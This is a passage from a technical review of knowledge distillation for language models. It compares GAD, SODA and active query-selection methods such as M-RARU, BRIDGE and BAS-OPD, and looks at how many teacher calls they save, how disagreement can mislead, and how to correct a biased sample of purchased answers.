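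In a full GAD run, the spread of scores was below 15% of its overall level in about 8.5% of prompt groups. GRPO divides by this spread, so tiny and possibly random differences turn into full-sized training signals. Cui and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each group's sorted scores towards the spacing of a normal distribution, then enlarge the clearer differences before updating the student. This cut the share of such groups to below 2%, and the remaining ones all contained eight identical answers. A 3-billion-parameter student's score on held-out chat prompts rose from 48.4 to 50.2, while computing time increased by about 0.1% or less. However, the penalty pushes every group towards the same spread, even when the eight answers are about equally good and ranking them means little.

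### Doing without the judge

*SODA* drops the adversarial game. Before training, the student answers every prompt once. After a short warm-up on the teacher's answers, the trainer applies DPO with the teacher's answer as preferred and the student's original answer as rejected. In tests with four students and four sets of prompts, this matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 cases, by 0.9 points on average. Training a 7-billion-parameter student took about 4 hours instead of 40 and used 27% less memory per processor.

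The rejected answers need to come from the student itself. Replacing them with another model's answers, or with deliberately poor ones, lowered scores by about one to two points. Collecting fresh answers from the same student during training also lowered scores. A 3-billion-parameter student's score fell from 49.2 to 48.5 when new answers were collected after 100 steps, and to 47.8 when they were collected after 200. *SODA* attributes this to a partly trained student's answers no longer being reliably worse than the teacher's. Jia's fixed labels have the same problem. For this reason, *SODA* limits the method to small students and warns that it may fail at around 72 billion parameters.

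The result weakens the case for GAD's resource-intensive loop. It is still unclear whether the repaired versions justify the resources they use, because each of the three teams compared its method with GAD and plain fine-tuning but not with the other two teams' methods.

### The prompts stay the same

GAD and its successors don't choose prompts. Ye and colleagues sampled theirs from a public collection of conversations, and Ma and colleagues reused 192,014 of the stored answers without making any new teacher calls. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark of methods for copying models, therefore gives *SODA* and plain fine-tuning the same stored answers. A trainer could combine such a method with query selection, first choosing which prompts to send to the teacher and then learning more from each answer.

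Training does not make the judge's scores comparable across prompts, because the constant $c(x)$ in the formula for the ideal score cancels out of the judge's loss. The trainer could have the student answer every prompt in the pool and request the teacher's answer wherever the judge gives a low score, but a low score may reflect the prompt rather than the student's answer. The judge can compare several student answers to one prompt. A wide spread in their scores would mark a prompt that the student handles unevenly, but this would still miss confident errors.

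## How many teacher calls has selection saved?

To measure a saving in teacher calls, a researcher trains the same student twice, once on chosen prompts and once on random ones, and counts the calls each version needs to reach the same score. The share saved is

$$1 - \frac{n_{\text{chosen}}}{n_{\text{random}}}.$$

Ji and colleagues halved the number of preference labels, which is a saving in roughly this sense. Many studies instead fix the number of calls and compare the students' scores, which shows whether selection helps but not how many calls it saves. Others compare the chosen prompts only with the full pool, which leaves open whether a random subset would have done just as well.

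### Sorting comments and headlines

The largest reported saving, up to 80%, comes from Luccioli and colleagues in November 2025. (Luccioli and colleagues also released the study as a Federal Reserve staff working paper, a series for preliminary work.) Their method is called multi-class randomized accept/reject uncertainty sampling, or M-RARU. The trainer draws a prompt at random from the pool and sends it to the teacher with probability

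$$P(\text{accept}) = 1 - p_{(1)},$$

which is the least-confidence score from earlier. If the student gives its top label a probability of 0.6, the prompt has a 40% chance of going to the teacher. At 0.99, the chance is 1%. The trainer keeps drawing until 25 prompts have passed, then retrains the student.

This avoids scoring the whole pool in every round. One student accepted 36% of the prompts it drew from a pool of 125,179, so it needed about 70 predictions to fill a batch. The randomness also gives prompts that the student answers confidently but wrongly a small chance of reaching the teacher, but this uses up teacher calls. In a hypothetical pool with 10,000 prompts at 0.99 confidence and 100 at 0.5, one pass would accept about 100 of the confident prompts and 50 of the uncertain ones.

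The teacher was Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, which the researchers ran on their own machine. It classified public comments on Federal Reserve announcements by five types of commenter, and 12,288 news headlines by the GDP trend they suggested. Four of the five students were traditional classifiers that took an embedding of each text as input, and the fifth was DistilBERT, a small language model. Each student could use at most about 6,200 teacher labels.

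| Student | Task and target | Calls with M-RARU | Calls with random choice | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Comments, 80% balanced accuracy | 1,200 | over 6,275 | at least 81% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | Comments, 90% accuracy | 1,825 | over 6,275 | at least 71% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Comments, 90% accuracy | 2,250 | over 6,275 | at least 64% |
| Random forest | Headlines, 75% accuracy | 2,200 | over 6,150 | at least 64% |
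| Support vector machine | Comments, 90% accuracy | 875 | 2,075 | 58% |
| DistilBERT | Typical result | – | – | 10–20% |
| Random forest | Comments, plain accuracy | – | – | little or none |

The random forest has both the best and the worst result on the same comments because the two results use different measures. Balanced accuracy is the average of the student's accuracy on each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. If 90% of comments came from the general public, a student that always gave that answer would have a plain accuracy of 90% and a balanced accuracy of 20%. Random selection uses most of its calls on the common classes, while selection by uncertainty directs calls to the rare ones. The 80% saving is therefore a good result for someone who cares about rare classes, but it is weak evidence about plain accuracy.

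DistilBERT is the closest of the five to the language models people usually distil, and it gained least, in a single run. Luccioli and colleagues suggest this is because its probabilities are overconfident and it already learns well from random examples. They report only targets that M-RARU could reach within the budget, so a target that only random choice reached wouldn't appear. They compared M-RARU only with random choice, so the experiment can't show whether plain margin sampling would have saved as much.

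These savings amount to little money. At the invented price of one cent per call used earlier, the 1,200 calls avoided with the support vector machine would have cost 12 dollars. A call that returns only a one-word label would cost less than a cent, so the savings would be even smaller.

### Reasoning questions on a small budget

Le and colleagues (December 2025) had GPT-4 write out its reasoning, which makes each answer more expensive. Their method, BRIDGE, places an assistant model with 7 billion parameters between GPT-4 and students with 350 to 560 million parameters. Choosing the prompts and training the assistant takes four stages:

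1. The trainer fine-tunes the assistant on the known correct answers to 10% of the questions, and never sends those questions to GPT-4.
2. The assistant scores each remaining question by $-\log p(y^*)$, where $p(y^*)$ is the probability it gives to the correct answer.
3. The trainer groups similar questions into 16 clusters and divides the calls among them roughly by size. Within each cluster, it picks the questions with the highest average of difficulty and distance from a few well-spread examples, both on a scale from 0 to 1.
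4. GPT-4 writes its reasoning and answer once for each chosen question, and the assistant trains on both.

The assistant then answers every question in the dataset, and the student learns from those answers.

In the third stage, for example, suppose one question has a difficulty of 0.75 and a distance of 0.2, and another has a difficulty of 0.4 and a distance of 0.8. Their averages are 0.475 and 0.6, so the easier but more unusual question goes to GPT-4 first.

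The difficulty score uses the correct answer, so it also flags questions that the assistant answers confidently but wrongly. This requires a labelled dataset, but GPT-4's reasoning can still add much more than the labels alone. On legal questions, fine-tuning the assistant on every correct answer raised its accuracy from 52.0% to 53.2%, while using GPT-4's reasoning on 10% of the questions raised it to 65.8%.

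With only 5% of the questions sent to GPT-4, the students averaged 30.3% on medical questions, compared with about 27% for students trained directly on GPT-4's answers to all of them. This twentyfold saving may not come from selection alone, because the first group also had the assistant and extra training in following instructions. When Le and colleagues tested selection by replacing it with random choice at the same budget, the students' average fell from 33.3% to 27.8%.

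An average gain of 5.5 points is substantial, but the three students' gains varied widely, at 0.3, 4.2 and 12.1 points. Another table in the paper assigns the same three final scores to different students, so the individual gains are uncertain, though the average isn't affected. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and one student scored below that with random selection. Selection by disagreement seems to have helped, but the students it helped still scored close to the guessing rate, while GPT-4 scored 94%. Le and colleagues also tried Lion on these small students, and two of the three ended up with lower average scores than before training.

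### Choosing among the student's own attempts

*BAS-OPD* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied selection to on-policy distillation. The student, a 4-billion-parameter model, answers questions about whole images. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student and sees only the part of the image needed for the answer. In each training step, the student writes 224 answers, and the trainer sends 56 of them to the teacher for feedback.

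The researchers compared three ways of picking those 56: at random, by the student's average entropy, or with a small network that predicts how useful the teacher's feedback will be. The network sees six numbers, such as the student's entropy, the length of its answer and the size of the relevant part of the image. It learns from earlier calls, where the usefulness of the feedback was the average over tokens of

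$$d_t \times o_t \times c_t.$$

Here $d_t$ is the JS divergence between the two models' probabilities, $o_t$ is the share of the student's most probable tokens that are also among the teacher's most probable, and $c_t$ is the teacher's confidence. Feedback scores high if the teacher is confident and the two models assign different probabilities to tokens that are plausible under both. One call in ten goes to a random attempt, so that the network keeps learning about attempts it would otherwise skip.

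| Attempts sent to the teacher | Teacher calls | Tokens scored by the teacher | Average over seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 0 | 0 | 78.8 |
| Random quarter | 6,216 | 570,000 | 79.25 |
| Quarter with the highest entropy | 6,216 | 599,000 | 80.24 |
| Quarter chosen by the network | 6,216 | 342,000 | 81.60 |
| All | 24,864 | 2,168,000 | 79.76 |

The network was good at predicting which feedback would be useful. In a check on 2,240 attempts, the quarter it ranked highest contained 58% of the total usefulness, compared with 73% for a perfect ranking and 25% for a random one. Predicting disagreement from earlier calls can therefore work well, at least on prompts from the same source.

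It is less clear whether this makes the student better, because each method was run only once. When Chen and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time, all four reduced versions scored between 77.9 and 78.8, below random choice. Removing only the random calls, which make up one in ten, lowered the score by 2.8 points, more than the full method's lead over random choice. Either the method is very sensitive to its settings or scores vary a lot from run to run. The score used to choose queries also requires the teacher's token probabilities, so the method can't be used with a black-box teacher.

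*Spend Teacher Tokens Where They Matter* (2026) uses a simpler rule. The student tries each prompt several times, and the trainer drops prompts on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. In controlled experiments, the rule helped when budgets were held equal at 5% of the usual teacher input. But it requires a way to check the attempts without the teacher. It also drops prompts that the student consistently gets wrong, including those where it is confidently wrong.

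### Two older results

The earlier evidence for margin sampling from Ramírez and colleagues shows a gain in the accuracy of the whole service, but not in that of the final student. In the service they studied, requests arrive one at a time, and either the student or the teacher, a paid OpenAI model, answers each one. Averaged over four tasks and a range of budgets, the service was 75.7% accurate when it sent the teacher requests with a small margin, 72.8% when it sent random requests, and 74.5% when it spent the whole budget on the first requests to arrive. The final students were 70.1% accurate with margin sampling and 70.2% with the first requests, which were in effect a random sample because requests arrived in random order.

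Selection improved the service because the teacher itself answered the requests the student found hard. It didn't produce a better student, which is the goal of distillation. The teacher made more mistakes on the selected requests, but that probably doesn't explain why the student was no better. When Ramírez and colleagues kept the teacher's wrong answers out of training, the final student improved by about two points whether they had selected requests by margin or taken the first ones.

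Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks Are More Productive Teachers Than Human Raters*, found a saving in image classification with a method called Active Mixup. They blended pairs of photographs to create a large pool from as few as 500 originals, then asked the teacher to label the blends the student was least confident about. On CIFAR-10, the student reached 86.8% accuracy with 80,000 chosen blends. They say matching that takes about 160,000 random blends, so selection would halve the number of teacher calls. But they quote 85.18% accuracy for 80,000 random blends and report the same figure elsewhere for 80,000 blends chosen in a single round, so the comparison may partly be between choosing once and choosing repeatedly.

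Without a limit of one blend per pair of photographs, the chosen images included many near-duplicates, and selection did worse than random choice.

In another CIFAR-10 test, Active Mixup used 96% fewer photographs than ordinary distillation but only 20% fewer teacher calls, and its student was less accurate. The student reached 74.6% accuracy with 2,000 photographs and 40,000 calls, compared with 80.0% for ordinary distillation with 50,000 of each.

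### Tokens, time and storage

A reduction in calls can be larger or smaller than the reduction in tokens. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the network cut calls by 75% and teacher-scored tokens by 84%, because it favoured short answers of about 55 tokens. The answers chosen by entropy averaged 96 tokens, against 87 for all answers, so tokens fell by only 72%. This somewhat supports the earlier suspicion that choosing hard prompts leads to longer answers, although here the student wrote the text.

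Total training time fell by less than 10%. The teacher's computation had taken only 9% of the time to begin with, and most of the rest went to tasks such as generating the student's answers, which selection didn't reduce. Chen and colleagues warn that the machines weren't fully comparable, so this small saving is uncertain.

Tavor, Ebenspanger and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation*, report much larger savings of other kinds. They distilled an 8-billion-parameter teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 80 million tokens of web text. Training only on the 20% of token positions where the student had the highest entropy raised its average score from 64.4 to 64.8. But the teacher still had to process every text, so this saved no teacher calls.

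Tavor and colleagues saved time by selecting whole texts. They used only the fifth with the highest average entropy, which cut the run from 22 hours 52 minutes to 7 hours 1 minute, a reduction of about 70%. This selection reduces the number of texts the teacher has to process by 80%.

The 80% storage saving applies when a trainer stores the teacher's probabilities for later use. Tavor and colleagues calculate that, for 100 billion tokens, storing a probability for every word in the vocabulary at every position would take 10,000 terabytes. Storing a sample of 64 per position would take 19.2 terabytes, and doing so for only a fifth of the texts would take 3.84 terabytes. The 80% saving comes from this last reduction. A trainer with a black-box teacher has no probabilities to store, so the saving doesn't apply.

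### How good is random choice?

Training on a random fifth of the texts worked almost as well in that experiment. The student averaged 61.9 before distillation, 64.0 after training on random texts, 64.2 on high-entropy texts and 64.4 on all of them. The random texts therefore gave 84% of the full improvement, and the high-entropy texts gave 92%. Tavor and colleagues also chose texts by the measured KL divergence between teacher and student. Scoring then took nearly ten hours instead of two, and the student again reached 64.2. With this pair of models, selecting by entropy worked as well as selecting by measured disagreement, but neither was much better than random selection.

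*Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) found a similar pattern in on-policy distillation. A student with 600 million parameters reached similar accuracy whether it trained on 48 random prompts or 48 chosen for difficulty. In both cases it generated 14,080 answers for the teacher to judge, about 293 per prompt, so training on few prompts still took many teacher calls.

Random choice is a weak baseline when the pool has rare classes or many near-duplicates. A fairer test would also include a rule that spreads calls evenly over groups of similar prompts and ignores difficulty. Le and colleagues write that combining difficulty with variety worked better than either alone, but the table they cite compares only their full method with random choice, so variety may account for most of the improvement.

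### Scoring and retraining

Le and colleagues estimate that selection for 10,000 questions costs about 1 dollar locally, against 100 to 300 dollars in GPT-4 fees. This excludes training the assistant, which took about ten hours per dataset. Scoring takes up a larger share of the total when the teacher needs little compute. For Tavor and colleagues, computing entropy scores took two of the seven hours. Choosing texts at random would have taken about five hours, with a result 0.2 points lower.

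Retraining can take more compute than scoring. M-RARU retrains after every 25 labels, or about 35 times for 875 labels, which is easy with a support vector machine but impractical with a large language model. Such frequent retraining may be unnecessary. When Ramírez and colleagues retrained ten times as often, the accuracy of their service with margin sampling rose only from 75.7% to 75.8%.

### Larger budgets and longer answers

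If the budget covers the whole pool, chosen and random prompts are the same, so any saving must shrink to nothing at some point. The experiments don't show where, because Luccioli and colleagues stopped at 5% of the comments, and Le and colleagues, who went up to 70% of the medical questions, ran no random baseline at the larger budgets. In Le and colleagues' experiments, the assistant's accuracy rose quickly to 86% at a budget of 10% but gained only about four more points after that. The students kept improving, often fastest between 50% and 70%, so a trainer who stops at 10% may miss a good deal of improvement.

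More feedback can also make the student worse. When the network did the choosing, Chen and colleagues got average scores of 79.1, 81.6, 80.6 and 79.8 for budgets of 10%, 25%, 50% and 100%. *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable* (2026), which selects tokens within answers, also found no steady improvement between budgets of 5% and 50%, and some scores fell at the larger budgets. If poor feedback does harm, careful selection could keep its advantage even when calls are plentiful. But Chen and colleagues' peak at 25% comes from single runs, so it could be luck.

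There is much less evidence for open-ended writing than for classification. Le and colleagues had GPT-4 write long explanations, but they scored the students on multiple-choice questions and a three-way classification. Tavor and colleagues included one test of following written instructions. Students scored 20.8 on it with high-entropy texts, 20.6 with random ones and 20.5 with all of them. None of these experiments measures how many paid calls selection saves when the student has to write something like a legal summary.

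The table compares each method with random choice unless otherwise noted. "Not measured" means that the researchers compared scores at an equal number of calls or texts.

| Study | Teacher and student | Task | Random choice | Selection | Calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Copy of the student that sees a crop; 4-billion-parameter student | Questions about images | 79.25 with 6,216 calls | 81.60 with 6,216 calls | Not measured; 75% fewer than using all attempts |
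| Tavor and colleagues | 8-billion-parameter teacher; 1.7-billion-parameter student | General language tests | 64.0 with a fifth of the texts | 64.2 with a fifth of the texts | Not measured |
| Le and colleagues | GPT-4, through an assistant; students under 1 billion parameters | Medical multiple choice | 27.8% | 33.3% with the same calls | Not measured |
| Luccioli and colleagues, best case | Gemma 3; random forest | Comments, balanced accuracy | Over 6,275 calls for 80% | 1,200 calls for 80% | At least 81% |
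| Luccioli and colleagues, language-model student | Gemma 3; DistilBERT | Comments and headlines | – | – | 10–20% |
| Ramírez and colleagues | OpenAI's text-davinci-003; T5 language model | Four classification tasks, final student | 70.2% (first requests) | 70.1% with margin | No sign of a saving |
| Wang and colleagues | Two image classifiers | CIFAR-10 | About 87% with 160,000 calls | 86.8% with 80,000 calls | About half, if the baseline was random |

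## What does disagreement reveal, and when does it mislead?

Savings vary so widely partly because a student and teacher can disagree for several reasons, and only some of them justify a call. The simplest reason is that the student hasn't learned something yet. Suppose a bank is distilling a paid teacher into a small model that answers questions about loans. The student may treat a balloon payment, a large sum due at the end of a loan, as an ordinary instalment. A few teacher answers could correct this for every loan of that kind, so these calls are the most worth paying for.

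Other disagreements persist because the student is too small. The teacher may correctly work out the total cost of a loan whose interest rate changes five times, while the student loses track after the third change. Training on the teacher's answer might teach the student that one total but not the calculation, so giving it a calculator would work better. Disagreements can also persist when the teacher relies on information the student can't see. *Temporal Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains models to follow changes in a video from a few frames, warns that a student may struggle to learn from such a teacher. In its experiments, training the student to match the true state of the scene gave 33.9% accuracy, while training it to match the predictions of one teacher model gave 35.1%.

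Sometimes the teacher is wrong. If the correct fee on a loan is 100 dollars, the student answers 90 and the teacher answers 120, the two differ by 30 dollars. A trainer who buys the teacher's answer and trains on it may double the student's error from 10 dollars to 20. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyses the gap between a student's true error and its distance from the teacher. With squared errors, a correct answer $y$, a teacher answer $t$ and a student answer $s$, the gap is

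$$(y-s)^2 - (t-s)^2 = (y-t)^2 + 2(y-t)(t-s).$$

If the student copies the teacher perfectly, $t-s$ is zero and the student is left with exactly the teacher's error.

Randomness produces disagreement even between identical models. Suppose the teacher recommends approving a borderline application in 60% of its answers and referring it to a human in 40%. A student with the same probabilities would disagree with it 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and one more teacher answer would teach the student little. The bank can estimate how common such disagreement is by sending a small random sample of prompts to the teacher twice and counting how often the teacher disagrees with itself.

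The last cause of disagreement is style or refusal. The teacher may add a warning to consult an adviser, or decline to say whether a customer should stop paying, while the student answers. A bank that cares only about correct answers can skip these prompts, but one that wants the student to imitate the teacher has to include them. Even then, more calls may not be enough. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, raising the number of random training prompts from 500 to 4,000 increased the similarity of the student's answers to the teacher's from 0.834 to 0.863, and agreement on whether to refuse rose only from 86.1% to 87.6%.

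### Disagreement is a poor sign of error

Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026) found in *DiffGate* that average disagreement did not distinguish wrong student answers from correct ones in mathematics, and did so only weakly in programming. They used a student of 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher of 8 billion, and averaged the gap between the two models' token probabilities over each student answer. A randomly chosen wrong answer had a larger gap than a randomly chosen correct one 50% and 49% of the time in mathematics and 60% of the time in programming; chance would give 50%. Aggregating disagreement in a way that also reflected answer length predicted errors better, but mainly because of the length. Within a wrong answer, a large gap could fall on an ordinary word instead of the decisive mistake.

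Tiwari and colleagues therefore use an automatic checker to decide which answers get teacher feedback. The student makes several attempts at a problem, and the teacher's feedback counts only on failed attempts, with a weight of

$$(1-p)^\gamma,$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that succeeded and $\gamma$ sets how strongly difficulty matters. They also limit each token's feedback to between −2 and 2, so that a few extreme gaps can't dominate. Compared with the same reinforcement learning without a teacher, this raised average accuracy in programming by 1.7 and 1.8 points for two students. In mathematics, average accuracy stayed within half a point, but the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 1.1 and 3.9 points.

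The method needs a checker and the teacher's token probabilities. Someone who has a checker but can't see those probabilities could still use the first part of the method by running the student locally and sending the teacher only the problems the student fails.

### When the teacher finds the same prompts hard

Margin selection, which favours prompts where the student's top two labels are nearly tied, relies on the teacher to label those prompts more accurately than the student would. *Robust Active Distillation* (Baykal, Trinh and colleagues, 2022) found that this assumption often fails near the student's decision boundary. In one CIFAR-10 test, the teacher was 60.7% accurate and the student 49.4%, but the teacher tended to be wrong on the images with the smallest student margins. Training on these wrong labels can make the student more confident in its mistakes. The student did much better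 when the researchers used the true labels to select only small-margin images that the teacher got right, but a trainer doesn't normally have the true labels.

Their remedy needs only an estimate of how many prompts the teacher gets wrong. Let $g_i$ be the gain from prompt $i$ if the teacher is right, defined as 1 minus the student's margin. If the teacher is wrong, the trainer loses $w g_i$. Baykal and colleagues set up a game in which the trainer chooses a probability for each of $n$ prompts, and an opponent then decides which $m$ of them the teacher gets wrong. With prompts sorted from highest to lowest gain, the best probabilities are

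$$p_i = \frac{1/g_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} 1/g_j} \quad\text{for } i \le k, \text{ and 0 otherwise},$$

where $k$ is the number that maximises

$$\frac{k-(1+w)m}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}1/g_j}.$$

They set $w = 1 - m/n$, which keeps the expected gain from falling below zero.

Suppose five prompts have gains of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and the teacher gets one of them wrong. Then $w = 0.8$ and $k = 4$, and the probabilities are 18%, 21%, 28%, 33% and 0. The rule never selects the easiest prompt, and it selects the hardest less often than each of the next three. Since $p_i g_i$ is the same for all four, the opponent does equally well by picking any of them, and the expected gain is never below 0.365. Margin selection would always choose the first prompt, and would lose 0.72 if the teacher got it wrong. With a perfect teacher, $m = 0$ and the rule becomes ordinary margin selection.

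The method beat margin, entropy, random choice and several other rules on four image collections, even where the teacher was about 92% accurate. These tests used image classifiers, though, and in the CIFAR-10 example the teacher and student were close in ability. In the medical test by Le and colleagues, GPT-4 was so far ahead of its students that most questions that were hard for the students were easy for GPT-4. The trainer also needs some correct answers to estimate $m$. Baykal and colleagues argue for small budgets partly by putting the cost of a million GPT-3 answers at 6 million dollars, but the prices they quote work out to 6,000 dollars. At such prices, the accuracy lost to a wrong answer can easily matter more to the trainer than the fee.

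A trainer who can see the teacher's confidence can filter out unreliable answers directly. In *Learning with Less*, Li, Nag and colleagues (2024) keep texts on which the teacher is confident and the student is uncertain. On sentences from medical abstracts, their student reached 73.5% accuracy, compared with 70.4% with random selection, 69.0% when it trained on every teacher label, and 67.1% for the teacher itself. On four other text collections, the gain over using every label was 1.0 to 2.5 points. But the teacher has to label every text before filtering, so the method reduces training but not teacher calls.

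### Why the opposite rule can work too

In *Data-Efficient Stream-Based Active Distillation for Scalable Edge Model Deployment*, Manjah, Bary and colleagues (2025) prefer images on which the student is confident. Their student is a small vehicle detector on a traffic camera, and the teacher is a detector about twenty times larger on a server. The camera first measures the student's confidence on 720 frames, then keeps later frames whose confidence would have ranked in the top 10% of those, until it has eight times as many as it can send. It then picks a varied set from these, starting with a typical frame and repeatedly adding the one least similar to those already chosen.

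Across 15 cameras, the resulting students performed about as well as students trained on all the collected frames, which required eight times as many teacher labels. With enough training, they could outperform the general-purpose teacher on their own cameras. Doubling the number of frames collected provided most of the benefit of collecting extra ones. Manjah and colleagues took the confidence rule from a method they introduced in 2023, so these results are stronger evidence about the variety filter than about confidence.

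The loss used by Baykal and colleagues helps explain how both rules can work. If the teacher is right with probability $c$, a prompt with gain $g$ has an expected value of $cg - (1-c)wg$, where $w$ scales the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose $w = 0.5$. A confident prompt with a gain of 0.2, on which the teacher is right 95% of the time, is worth 0.185. An uncertain prompt with a gain of 0.9 is worth 0.63 if the teacher is right 80% of the time, but only 0.09 if it is right 40% of the time. The uncertain prompt is the better choice when the teacher is right on it more than about 47% of the time.

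Traffic frames also differ from single-label images because one frame can contain several objects. The camera scores a frame using only the student's most confident detection, but the teacher labels the whole frame. A frame with a high confidence score can therefore still give the trainer useful corrections. For example, the student may detect one obvious car but miss three other vehicles.

### Which disagreements can the student learn from?

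Even a correct teacher answer may not help if the student can't absorb it. *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable*, from May 2026, tests this token by token. The researchers collected partial answers written by the student and froze them. After training the student, they measured on the same partial answers how far its next-token probabilities had moved towards the teacher's:

$$G = \mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_{\text{before}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_{\text{after}}).$$

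Here $p_T$ is the teacher's distribution, and the other two are the student's before and after training. The text is frozen because a trained student would write different answers, and the comparison would then mix the effect of learning with a change of context.

The study uses a second quantity, $C$, to split disagreement into two kinds. $C$ is the total probability the teacher gives to the student's 16 most likely tokens. Suppose the student ranks "rise" first and "fall" second. If the teacher gives most of its probability to "fall", $C$ is high, because "fall" is already among the student's likely tokens. If the teacher gives most of its probability to a word outside the student's top 16, $C$ is low. The study scales both disagreement and $C$ to run from 0 to 1, then multiplies disagreement by $C$ to get learnable disagreement, or teachability, and by $1-C$ to get incompatible disagreement.

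Learnable disagreement predicted the student's progress about twice as strongly as incompatible disagreement. The difference was clearest on tokens where the student was confident but far from the teacher. Among these tokens, training on those with high learnable disagreement brought the student closer to the teacher, while training on those with low learnable disagreement moved it further away. When the researchers kept about 3% of all tokens, choosing them by teachability reduced the KL divergence by 0.047, compared with 0.033 for raw disagreement, 0.021 for random choice and 0.018 for entropy.

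Results on real tasks are less clear. The table shows averages over six tests for a 4-billion-parameter student. The combined selectors pick a token if either of their two measures is high.

| Teacher | Selector | 5% of tokens | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Entropy | 56.95 | 56.69 | 57.56 | 53.90 |
| 8 billion | Entropy or disagreement | 56.20 | 56.81 | 58.46 | 55.74 |
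| 8 billion | Entropy or teachability | 57.89 | 56.52 | 57.46 | 57.25 |
| 14 billion | Entropy | 53.56 | 53.39 | 53.62 | 52.76 |
| 14 billion | Entropy or disagreement | 53.83 | 53.62 | 53.93 | 52.12 |
| 14 billion | Entropy or teachability | 54.47 | 54.10 | 53.15 | 52.95 |

Token selection helped with the smaller teacher but not with the larger one. With the smaller teacher, selecting by teachability alone scored 57.35, 56.87 and 57.90 at budgets of 5%, 10% and 50%, compared with 53.71 for training on all tokens. With the larger teacher, it scored 53.58, 54.65 and 52.16 at the same budgets, compared with 54.64 for all tokens. Each score comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or less mean little.

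The result is more convincing for a badly matched pair, a 14-billion-parameter teacher from the DeepSeek family and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student. The student's average was 29.98 before training. It fell to 28.76 after training on all tokens and to 19.94 after training on the 10% with the highest entropy, but rose slightly, to 30.62, after training on 10% chosen by teachability.

These budgets count the tokens used in training, and the teacher still has to process every answer, so the method saves no teacher calls. It also needs token probabilities, which a black-box teacher doesn't provide. A trainer with such a teacher could try something similar after each call, by sampling the student several times and checking whether any of its answers agrees with the teacher's. If one attempt in sixteen agrees, the student can probably learn the answer. If none ever agrees on a certain kind of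 prompt, the trainer may want to stop sending that kind to the teacher.

### Correcting a biased teacher

If the teacher leans the wrong way on a prompt, collecting more of its answers won't necessarily help. Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026) prove this with a small example in *Iterative Calibration and Learning*. Eight yes-or-no prompts are split into two groups of four. The correct answers are yes, yes, no, yes in the first group and yes, yes, no, no in the second. The teacher leans the right way on the first three prompts in each group but leans slightly towards yes on the last, which is wrong in the second group. The student is so simple that it has to use the same probability of yes for every prompt in a group.

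Their objective also penalises the student for moving far from a pre-trained model. The best student under this objective outputs yes 62% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second. A student that matches the teacher as closely as it can outputs yes 58% and 57% of the time. This closer match is correct 51.9% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the best student, even though the teacher is correct 67.7% of the time, more often than any possible student. The gap between the two students is small, but collecting more teacher answers does not remove it.

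Their remedy uses prompts whose answers the trainer can check (the source) to correct the teacher on prompts whose answers it can't check (the target). Each round has four steps:

1. The teacher starts an answer to a source prompt, and the trainer stops it at a random token.
2. The teacher and the student each propose the next token. A pre-trained reference model chooses between the two and finishes the answer.
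3. A checker gives the finished answer a reward $R$ between 0 and 1. The trainer keeps the comparison with probability $e^{(R-1)/\lambda}$, so better answers count more often. If it keeps the comparison, it adjusts a corrected copy of the teacher.
4. The student trains on target prompts to match the corrected copy.

Hu and colleagues prove that the student's expected shortfall against the best student of its kind falls at least as fast as $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ rounds. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many rounds. The proof assumes that one set of corrections works for both source and target prompts. If the corrections transfer imperfectly, an error remains that can grow with the length of the answer. They report no experiments on language models. The method also needs the teacher's parameters and internal features, so someone who only buys the teacher's text can't use it. That person could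 still test the teacher on prompts with known answers in each topic and avoid buying answers on topics where it does badly.

### Reading the purchased answers as a sample

A trainer who has collected the teacher's answers can also measure how often the student and teacher disagree, but choosing which prompts to send distorts that rate. Suppose a pool has 10,000 prompts. The models disagree on 40% of the 1,000 prompts with the highest acquisition scores and on 2% of the other 9,000. That makes 400 + 180 = 580 disagreements, or 5.8% of the pool. If the trainer queries the teacher on only the top 1,000, the recorded rate is 40%, almost seven times the rate for the whole pool.

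The trainer can correct this if every prompt had a known chance of selection. For example, if each high-scoring prompt goes to the teacher with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.05, the trainer sends, on average, 500 high-scoring prompts with 200 disagreements and 450 others with 9 disagreements. The disagreement rate in the raw log is therefore 22%. But each selected high-scoring prompt represents two in the pool, and each of the others represents twenty. The weighted total is 200 × 2 + 9 × 20 = 580 disagreements, which is again 5.8% of the pool.

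Beygelzimer and Dasgupta (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, used such weights to correct the bias in training. The correction can be exact because the learner sets the selection probabilities itself (*On the reusability of samples in active learning*, 2022), but it can still be noisy. In the example, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, slightly better than the 0.7 from sampling the same number of prompts at random. If the lower probability were 0.01 instead of 0.05, each disagreement found at that probability would count a hundred times, and the standard error would more than double, to about 1.35 points. The accept-or-reject rule that Luccioli and colleagues used at the Federal Reserve has known probabilities, so a trainer who records them can reweight the log.

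A pure top-$k$ rule gives every prompt below the cut-off zero probability of selection, so no weighting can correct for leaving them out. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) show in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that the estimate is then too low by exactly the amount the ignored prompts would have added. In the example, the trainer would find 400 disagreements in a pool of 10,000 and estimate a disagreement rate of 4.0%, which is 1.8 points too low. The log would look the same whether the student and teacher disagreed on 0% or 30% of the ignored prompts.

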